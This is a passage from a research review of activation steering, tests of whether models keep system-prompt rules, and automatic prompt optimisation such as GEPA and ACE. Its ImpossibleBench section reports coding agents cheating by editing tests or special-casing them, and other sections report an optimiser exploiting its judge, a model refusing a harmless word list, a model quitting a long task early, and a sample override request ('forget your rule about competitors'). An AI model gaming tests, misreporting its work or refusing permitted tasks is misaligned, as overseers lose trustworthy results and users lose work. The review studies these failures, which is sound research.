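Steering gives less control as the request becomes finer, while prompting stays near 3 at all three levels. A vector averaged over many replies can push a model towards sounding independent, but it seems to contain little about one particular word, which a prompt can name. Xu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the results of AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. At the broadest level, steering can match or beat prompting, and Jin and colleagues tried to set broad traits of this kind by degrees.

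Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, also found that surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than broader styles. They produced 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts. Averaged across all strengths, including many that nobody would choose, steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. Replies tended not to express the concept when steering was too weak and to become incoherent when it was too strong, so the best results were in between. But the position and width of this useful range varied so much between concepts that a developer would have to find it separately for each one.

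The ranking of steering methods may also change. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to AxBench by using labelled data to choose and label sparse-autoencoder features more carefully. Their features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning, but AxBench had ranked fine-tuning below prompting as well.

Comparisons that favour steering tend to calibrate it more carefully than prompts, an advantage that has little to do with the model's internals. Jin and colleagues measured a curve and then looked up the setting they needed, and a developer could do the same with prompts. The dishwasher company could write ten versions of its instruction on formality, score a hundred replies to each, and pick the version closest to the level it wants. Written versions may leave gaps, as "barely" and "slightly" did in the lottery, and the company would have to repeat the work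 for a new model, as Jin and colleagues had to after retraining their network. A fair test would put the same effort into measuring prompts and steering, set the same targets for both, and score them on questions not used in the measuring.

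## Tests of whether models keep to the rules in a system prompt

A support agent that promises refunds against a written rule, even once in fifty conversations, is a bigger problem than one that sounds stiffer than the company wanted. Developers therefore expect more reliability from rules than from any other prompt component. Researchers test that reliability by keeping a rule fixed and making it harder to follow, for example with a user who wants something else, a long list of other rules, or fifty turns of conversation. Models follow most of these rules under easy conditions, so the tests mainly measure whether they keep following them under harder ones.

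### Obedience comes from training

A model's obedience to its system prompt is learned in training, not enforced by code. The prompt reaches the network as tokens, just as the user's messages do, so training has to teach the model which tokens take precedence. People who set out to break a prompt can often find text that does it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that learned precedence can fail by accident as well as under attack. They found that DeepSeek's R1 model, whose input format gave system messages no special marking, did poorly on many of their tests.

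Each company chooses the order of authority that it trains its models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks operators below the company and above users, so an operator's prompt can change defaults such as the tone or the range of topics, and a user can't undo those changes. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, has a similar order. Operators can restrict or adjust Claude's defaults and decide how much of that users may change, but they can't turn Claude against the users it is serving. Under either document, the dishwasher company can limit its agent to questions about dishwashers. Both documents describe what the companies aim for, and the models have to be tested to find out how close they come.

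Mu and colleagues tested models with system prompts that people had written for real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, which are instructions that a reply clearly either follows or breaks. In one test, the assistant was supposed to write sales emails and decline everything else. A user who couldn't cancel an Apple TV subscription asked it for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

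The researchers then fine-tuned small models on data that included conversations based on 1,850 other prompts from the same sources. Training on better example replies brought modest gains. Adding direct preference optimisation, which pairs each good reply with a worse one and raises the good one's relative probability, brought large gains on some benchmarks. The resulting version of Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini specifically to respect the order of authority. This is good evidence that how well a model follows a system prompt depends on its weights as much as on the prompt, though GPT-4o wrote many of the good replies and also judged some of the tests.

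Mu and colleagues also changed how the models choose tokens. One method amplifies the system prompt's effect on the model's token scores, much like Dong and colleagues' method. It helped the original Llama 3.1 8B on most benchmarks but did little for the fine-tuned version, perhaps because training had already had the same effect. Asking models to check and edit their own replies gave mixed results.

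Newer models seem to handle simple conflicts fairly well. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations and used a model judge to score the replies. When a rule forbade a topic, the models refused 74% of the time and gave some or all of what the user wanted in only 9% of cases. When a rule forbade disparaging a brand, the models clearly or partially violated it in 3% of cases. They fully answered 92% of questions on permitted topics, so they weren't keeping the rules by refusing everything.

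Models kept to a rule more reliably when users openly challenged it than when an ordinary-looking request happened to conflict with it. For the dishwasher company, a customer who says "forget your rule about competitors" may be less of a problem than one who asks for a table of the quietest machines on the market.

### How many rules a model can keep

Models can also break rules that don't conflict with what the user asks for. In another test, Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 such if-then rules to the prompt of an adventure game, and every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew.

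In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes how the decline differed between models. Reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem before answering, were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell linearly, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

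These figures went out of date within a year. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that the test was repeated in May 2026 with a larger vocabulary, because the new models were close to perfect at 500 words. GPT 5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Some failures were new. Opus refused when the list happened to contain words that looked dangerous together, and GPT 5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite note that the report was too long to finish.

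Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, concludes that developers can now write very long and detailed prompts. But a rule to include a word is about the easiest to follow, because the model can copy the word from the list.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested more varied rules, with far less encouraging results. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table shows the percentage of replies that kept all of them.

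| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Arize measures the share of rules kept, while Eliav measures the share of replies with no mistakes. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50. If a model kept each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently, only $0.99^{80}$, or about 45%, of its replies would be perfect.

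That arithmetic doesn't account for the zeros, though. Sonnet 5's 94% with ten rules corresponds to about 99.4% for each rule, and at that rate roughly 60% of its replies would still be perfect with 80 rules. So each rule must have become harder to keep as the list grew. Part of the reason may be that dozens of required words have to fit into an essay of limited length.

Kutomanov objects that adding rules in such tests usually makes the task harder as well as the list longer. Kutomanov's own test uses meaningless text, and each rule replaces one word with another, so the rules can't interfere with each other. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word needed replacing. This test measures capacity more cleanly, but so far it covers only one old, small model on a task with no business use.

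Test results can depend as much on the judge as on the model. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and found that the number of instructions alone predicted success to within about 10%. According to Kutomanov's review, it also found that a model judge passed 66% of the replies to ten instructions, while a program passed 21%. A developer who relies on a model judge could therefore badly overestimate how well an agent keeps its rules.

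Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user message had no consistent effect in Eliav's experiment. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku's compliance was 6.6 points higher when the rules were in the user message, Gemini Flash's was 8.7 points lower, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The greater authority of a system prompt presumably matters when messages conflict, and these messages didn't. Formatting usually made little difference either, but with 40 rules, Gemini Flash's compliance was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose instead of plain lines. Some of its replies contained no essay, only a stray piece of its internal checking.

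Real instructions are also more complicated than lists of words. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark built from actual agent applications' prompts, which include conditional rules and tool descriptions. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the benchmark's instructions.

### Whether rules fade in long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". To check whether a chatbot was still following its prompt, they went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question and had a program score the new answer. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds and began to adopt its conversation partner's instructions.

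The researchers suspected the attention mechanism. A model divides its attention between the prompt's tokens and all later ones, and in a smaller Llama model the system prompt's share stayed level within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. The researchers proposed a method that boosts attention to the system prompt, and it did well in their own tests. Mu and colleagues later saw little improvement from it, which makes fading attention less convincing as the main cause.

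*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, simulating 1,400 of them with 50 turns each. The simulated user gave the rules, rather than a system prompt, and they were taken from real users' requests, such as answering without pronouns. With one rule from the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and with three rules it fell by 38%. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by up to 12% with one rule and up to 25% with three.

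The largest average drop in rule-following, 63%, came when the user added rules one at a time. This figure overstates how much rule-following faded, because the model had one rule to follow at the start and three at the end. But once models had all three rules, they still did worse than when they had received all three together.

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, so length alone can't explain the decline. Accuracy seems to depend on how much has happened since the rule appeared. This fits another result from Mu and colleagues, who put examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the real request. Adding more examples made the model more distracted when they were in separate turns, but not when they were all in one message.

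Other researchers report that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of three small or medium-sized models diverged from those of GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns. The divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing. They modelled the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise},$$

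where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink again, and the process settles around $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

The negative $b$ is weak evidence by itself, because fitting this equation to a short random walk also tends to give a negative value. A model can also diverge from GPT-4.1 without breaking a rule, and in the more realistic half of the study the models under test played the customers. The effect of the reminders is easier to trust because other tests gave similar results. In one that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points.

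The most informative of these studies, *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), compares what models remember with what they do. Kruthof gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add another component. On a separate copy of the conversation, each model had to restate the constraints. The models could nearly always do this, even when their proposals broke those constraints, so forgetting can't explain the violations. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, found that GPT-5.4 broke constraints it could restate in 8% of its runs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93%. Adherence suffered much less when models were only told to continue than when they were asked for improvements.

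Most of those breaches were mild, and their number depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, found breaches in 42% of its own runs. Human raters found an outright violation in 8% of proposals written in one go and in 37% of those written under pressure.

When a model's manner drifts, it tends to drift back towards the model's usual behaviour. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models with a sarcastic system prompt became less hostile over 100 turns, and models with a cold one became warmer.

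That usual behaviour can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of three open models that separates their normal assistant manner from other characters. They tracked the models along this direction in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to normal when they helped with code or writing, but moved away when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply well (it explained 53% to 77% of the variance) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. The shifts therefore look more like reactions to the current topic than a gradual change over the conversation. The models had no system prompt, however, so the study doesn't show whether a written rule would have prevented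 the drift.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in 57 real programming sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might now answer "Python". A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were, and the researchers compared these answers with ones given after meaningless text of the same length.

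The shift was present at the first measurement and didn't grow. Summarising the old history, as coding software does when the input gets too long, neither removed the shift nor made it worse. Its size is uncertain, because the average gap was only 0.165 points and five judges disagreed even about its direction. It also varied widely between models. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A reminder of about 78 tokens reversed the shift in nearly all the models. For the dishwasher company, repeating the important rules near the end of a long history is an easy precaution, though it would not have helped Kruthof's models much if they could already identify the rules they were breaking.

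### A rule that holds 98% of the time

Suppose the support agent keeps its rule about refunds in 98% of its turns. If every turn were an independent draw, the chance of getting through 50 turns without a breach would be

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Nearly two in three long conversations would then contain at least one forbidden promise. But the same 98% could lead to very different outcomes, depending on how the breaches are distributed.

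| Where the breaches fall | Conversations without a breach |
|---|---|
| Independently, in 2% of turns | 36% |
| Exactly once in every conversation | 0% |
| In a tenth of conversations, which have breaches in 20% of turns | 90% |
| In 2% of conversations, in every turn | 98% |

The second row could describe an agent that breaks the rule whenever a customer asks for a refund, if every customer asks once. The last two rows are closer to what happens when some customers ask repeatedly and most never ask. A breach also stays in the conversation history, where the model may treat it as an example to follow. A developer therefore can't tell from the rate per turn alone how many customers will receive a bad promise, and has to score whole conversations.

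*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows a written company policy while serving a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent has tools that read and change a database. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

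Their measure of reliability, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. These scores are historical, since the model dates from 2024, but the gap between them shows that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. A company can deal with concentrated failures more easily than random ones, because it can find the difficult cases and fix them or pass them to a person.

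The measure is an imperfect test of obedience. An agent that returns an item without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still end with the right database, and an agent that keeps every rule can still fail by choosing the wrong item. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds telecom support, where the customer also has tools to operate. This is closer to the dishwasher company's situation, since its agent can't press the machine's buttons.

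### When cheating is the easier way to finish

Some rules prevent an agent from reaching its goal. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification must fail such a test, so any agent that passes has cheated, for example by editing the test or writing code that recognises it.

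Researchers tried four prompts on one set of tasks, all with the rule "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The loosest also told the agent to pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to adapt the code to pass it. With the two looser prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of tasks. The strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from as much as 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. The wording had no significant effect on how well the models solved the ordinary versions of the tasks, so its effect on cheating was fairly independent of their performance on those versions.

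The strict prompt was less effective on larger tasks that involve several files. Compared with a looser prompt, it lowered GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who had tested the wording only on the small tasks would have thought the problem was solved.

Prompts that let agents end a task by flagging it for a human worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. One explanation is that the earlier setup made agents try again after each failed test, which by itself raised cheating slightly.

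The researchers also restricted what the agents could do. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but made the agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. A company can often enforce its own rules by similar restrictions. For example, a support agent without a refund tool can't issue refunds, though it can still promise them.

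## Studies that search for better prompts automatically

People wrote most of the prompts in the experiments so far. But if a prompt is the parameter of a policy, a program should be able to improve it, as training improves weights. Training uses a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. Written prompts have no gradient, because no wording is an arbitrarily small step away from "cite the manual". Some researchers instead train a separate model to choose or write the instruction, since that model's weights can be adjusted with an ordinary gradient. Others have a language model read failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, or build up a collection of written lessons.

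### Training a model to choose the instruction

In Chen and colleagues' system, a planner picks the dialogue moves and a prompted model carries them out. They tested the prompting half on persuasion and emotional support. The prompted replies scored higher in human and automatic ratings than both the replies of fine-tuned models and those in the original human dialogues. This shows that a fixed model can carry out a chosen move well, though choosing the right move is a separate problem.

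The planner can learn to choose by reinforcement learning. If it picks move $a$ in situation $s$ and the conversation earns reward $R$, a standard update to its parameters $\varphi$ is

$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\varphi \log \pi_\varphi(a \mid s),$$

where $b$ is the average reward so far and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the dishwasher company's planner is equally likely to choose "cite the manual" and "ask for the model number". It chooses the first, the customer's problem is solved ($R = 1$), and the average so far is 0.6. With one adjustable number per move and $\eta = 1$, the probability of citing the manual in that situation rises from 50% to about 60%. The gradient passes only through the planner, so the company can rent the language model and never see its weights.

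A planner like this can only choose among instructions that somebody has already written. StablePrompt, a 2024 method, instead trains a language model to write the whole prompt. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how much that training adds by freezing the prompt writer and keeping its best prompts. On text classification, the frozen and trained writers scored within half a percentage point of each other. Training raised scores by 1.8 points on the MMLU exam and by 2.3 points on a set of text-generation tasks. The models were small and old (Gemma 1.1, with 7 billion parameters), and researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *RLPE* (2026).

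### One round of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches for better prompts without using a numerical gradient. It needs a starting prompt, example tasks, a way to score each attempt, and comments that explain the score. It divides the examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, which it uses only to compare prompts.

Suppose the company starts with prompt A, which has two rules: "Cite the manual. Use at most 60 words." A reply scores 1 if it would solve the customer's problem and 0 otherwise. One round might go as follows, with invented details:

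1. The program picks a prompt from its pool, which so far contains only A.
2. It runs the agent on three conversations from the feedback set. The scores are 1, 0 and 0. According to the comments, one reply ran out of words before the last repair step, and another cited the manual for a different machine.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the comments, and writes prompt B: "Ask for the model number if it is missing, and cite that model's manual. Use at most 60 words, except for repair steps."
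4. The program runs B on the same three conversations. The scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the average has risen and B joins the pool. Otherwise the program would have discarded it.
5. The program scores B on the whole validation set.

| Prompt | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

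The next round can start from either A or B. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation conversation, unless another prompt does at least as well on every conversation and better on some. It then picks one of these prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of conversations on which it is best or tied for best. Here that number is two for A and three for B, so the program continues from A 40% of the time. This preserves whatever made A succeed in conversation 1. In tests on four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the prompt with the best average. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

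The written criticism serves as the gradient because it suggests which way to change the prompt. But following the criticism may not improve the prompt, so every rewrite has to pass a test.

When a system uses several prompts, GEPA can also merge prompts from two lines of descent. In the original experiments, merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini and hurt Qwen3 8B. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried nine configurations and found that merging could help both models with the right settings.

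### GEPA compared with training the weights

The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. For each task, GRPO has the model make a group of attempts and gives each attempt an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which is positive if its reward $r_i$ is above the group's average. The optimiser then changes the weights to make the better attempts more probable. The table shows the results in the current version of the paper for Qwen3 8B. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark.

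| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO on weights | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking personal data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
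| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's lead comes mainly from HotpotQA and HoVer, and the starting prompts help to explain it. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search was little more than "given a question and a summary, produce a query". It didn't mention that the query should find documents the first search had missed, which GEPA's prompt explains at length. GEPA also received comments listing the missing documents, whereas GRPO received only a number. The comparison therefore shows the value of richer feedback as well as of changing prompts rather than weights. A person who understood the system might have written much of the new prompt in a few minutes, but the comparison doesn't include a carefully hand-written prompt.

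On the mathematics benchmarks, where the task needs little explanation, GRPO won one and GEPA's lead on the other is negligible. (AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so GRPO's 6-point lead is worth about two of them.)

The abstract says that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure counts only the rollouts until GEPA found its best prompt, which took 678 on IFBench. Nobody running the search would know at that point that it could stop. Over the full budgets, GEPA uses 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts, which is still a large reduction.

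### How much the criticism adds

Chen also tested a much simpler search. A fixed model writes each prompt after seeing a few randomly chosen examples of the task, with no information about why earlier prompts failed. The program scores each prompt on validation questions and keeps the best one.

With GPT-4.1 mini, this search and GEPA both averaged 61.1 on the same six benchmarks, up from about 50 with the starting prompts. The simple search used 55% fewer rollouts on average. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 0.4 points higher. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and 5 points lower on HoVer. Giving the simple search six times as many rollouts on HotpotQA reduced GEPA's lead there to 1.3 points. These results are mostly from single runs, so the ranking on any one benchmark could change.

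Much of GEPA's gain may therefore come from testing several detailed prompts. Criticism could still help when an agent works in several steps and the final score doesn't show which step failed.

### Criticising each turn of a conversation

A failed conversation has the same problem, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Lin, Ruppik and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, borrow an idea from reinforcement learning to locate the mistake. Their method is called Reinforced Prompt Optimisation, and the idea is the temporal-difference error:

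$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

$V(s_t)$ is the predicted future reward at turn $t$, $r_t$ is any immediate reward, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. Suppose the support agent seems 70% likely to solve a problem, then asks for information the customer has already given, and its estimated chance of success drops to 40%. With no immediate reward or discount, the error is −0.3, which marks that turn as a mistake before the conversation ends.

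The method uses written feedback instead of calculating this number. After each turn, a language model writes down how the user is likely to feel, whether the conversation is likely to succeed, and what the agent should do differently. It then summarises these notes, and another model rewrites the prompt. In the full version, the rewriter also sees earlier prompts and the feedback on them, which the researchers call replay. Each round uses ten conversations and produces two candidate prompts, and the one that does better on a validation set goes forward.

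The table shows success rates on two tasks, averaged over five language models. In the first, the models acted as agents that wrote database queries for users who revealed their requirements gradually. In the second, an agent based on GPT-4o mini helped simulated users find and book hotels, restaurants and trains, and the five models wrote the feedback and the prompts for that agent.

| Method | Database queries | Travel and restaurants |
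|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| Feedback on the whole conversation | 38.8% | 56.5% |
| Feedback on every turn | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| Feedback on every turn, with replay | 47.7% | 61.9% |

Agents optimised with feedback on every turn scored only 1 or 2 points higher than those optimised with feedback on the whole conversation, and replay added more. The table has no row for whole-conversation feedback with replay, so the temporal-difference idea may contribute little to the final result. The optimised agents still scored far below the 74.3% that the same models achieved when users gave all the database requirements at once.

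### Keeping a list of lessons

Reflexion keeps a few notes about one task, while newer methods build a lasting collection for many tasks. Having a model rewrite the whole collection after each new experience is the obvious way to maintain it, but a rewrite can erase most of the notes and lower the agent's accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report an example from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse".

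The ACE method stores lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and two counters, and never rewrites the whole text. An item for the support agent might read "E4 on the 2026 models means a blocked filter; helpful 5, harmful 1". One model does the task and marks which items helped or misled it. A second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and compares embeddings to find and remove items that repeat each other. An error in one update can therefore damage a few items but can't erase the rest.

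With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. On two financial tasks, ACE raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%, compared with 72.5% for GEPA.

The results depend on the quality of the feedback. On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers (57.2%), because the agent could see when its code had failed. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent learned as it went along without correct answers. A support agent may be closer to the second case, since a customer who stops replying may have fixed the machine or given up.

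*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) adapts GRPO to written lessons. The model attempts each problem five times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it compares them and writes down what made the difference. It then adds a lesson to its library, modifies or deletes an old one, or leaves the library unchanged. With 100 practice problems and about $18, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025.

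Comparing attempts at the same problem seems to matter. When the model made up the same number of lessons without practice, they didn't help, and learning from one attempt per problem gave only 69.3% on the 2025 problems. The method also needs a capable model. With it, QwQ-32B's success rate on a single attempt at a web-search task dropped from 27.5% to 25.5%.

A successor from 2026, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, also lets agents revise the procedure for collecting lessons. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

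### What the search costs

The searches cost little to run; Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA for all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini. On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 rollouts and under three hours, while GEPA needed 1,434 rollouts and 15 hours. GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that run 20 full validations instead of 30.

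However, a long prompt costs money on every call. Chen's figures imply a price of about $0.40 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 mini. At that price, adding 2,000 tokens to a prompt costs $800 over a million calls, far more than the search. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Zhang and colleagues found that this discount cut ACE's input costs by 83% in one test. The simple search also produced much shorter prompts than GEPA, with 227 to 591 tokens compared with 984 to 2,309.

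These figures don't include the work of preparing the search. GEPA's HotpotQA run used 150 training questions and 300 validation questions, all with known answers. It also used code that listed the missing documents. The dishwasher company would have to collect its own conversations and decide what counts as a good reply in each.

### Prompts that fit the score too closely

A search keeps the prompt with the highest validation score, and that score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 prompts all succeed half the time, and the search tests each on 15 questions. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.25/15}$, or about 13 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will seem to succeed about 74% of the time. With 300 questions, it would seem to succeed about 55% of the time.

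Chen's search on AIME also used 20 prompts and 15 questions. The best prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 80% in validation and 48% on the test, and luck in the selection could explain most of that gap. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search raised validation scores but lowered test scores.

Chen reports an even larger gap on IFBench, from 96.7% on validation to 51.5% on the test, and attributes it to the same effect. But with 30 validation questions, luck would add at most about 17 points. A more likely reason for most of the gap is that IFBench's test deliberately uses kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training data. This is a separate risk for companies, because a prompt that works very well on last year's questions can do poorly on questions about a new product.

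A search can also raise a prompt's score by exploiting the judge that assigns it. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), the optimiser partly reconstructed the scoring rules from the feedback on failed attempts. About 0.035 of the gain came from exploiting the judge and 0.105 from better instructions. The paper also found no significant gains in accuracy on leading reasoning models, and one type of search was so unstable that some runs ended with scores as low as 0.13.

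*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did find a gain on a reasoning model. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a hand-written prompt gave a smaller gain that was not significant. Part of the improvement came from rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. These rules help if software reads the answers, but they don't make the model better at mathematics. GEPA's prompt also told the model to output only the final answer, which made replies about 30% faster.

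### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

Prompts that GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Other tests of transfer gave less encouraging results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gave the best prompts from seven models to other models on the same chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), 11 models used each other's optimised prompts on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *APO-DD* (2026), a study of separating interleaved conversations, some prompts optimised for a Qwen model did worse on a Gemma model than the starting prompt did.

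These results may differ because the prompts contain different kinds of information. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt explains a task that the starting prompt left unclear, and any capable model can use that explanation. A prompt that corrects one model's habitual mistakes is of little use to a model that makes different ones.

Optimising a prompt again for a new model doesn't always help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite in which neither automatic nor manual changes clearly improved on the old prompt. One optimiser reduced errors on the main test, but mostly by making the model say "I don't know" more often, and the model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell.

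### Where training the weights wins

The Youtu-Agent Team presents its $18 method as better than weight training that costs $10,000 or more. The comparison is between the first and last rows of this table.

| Model | What changed | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weights (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
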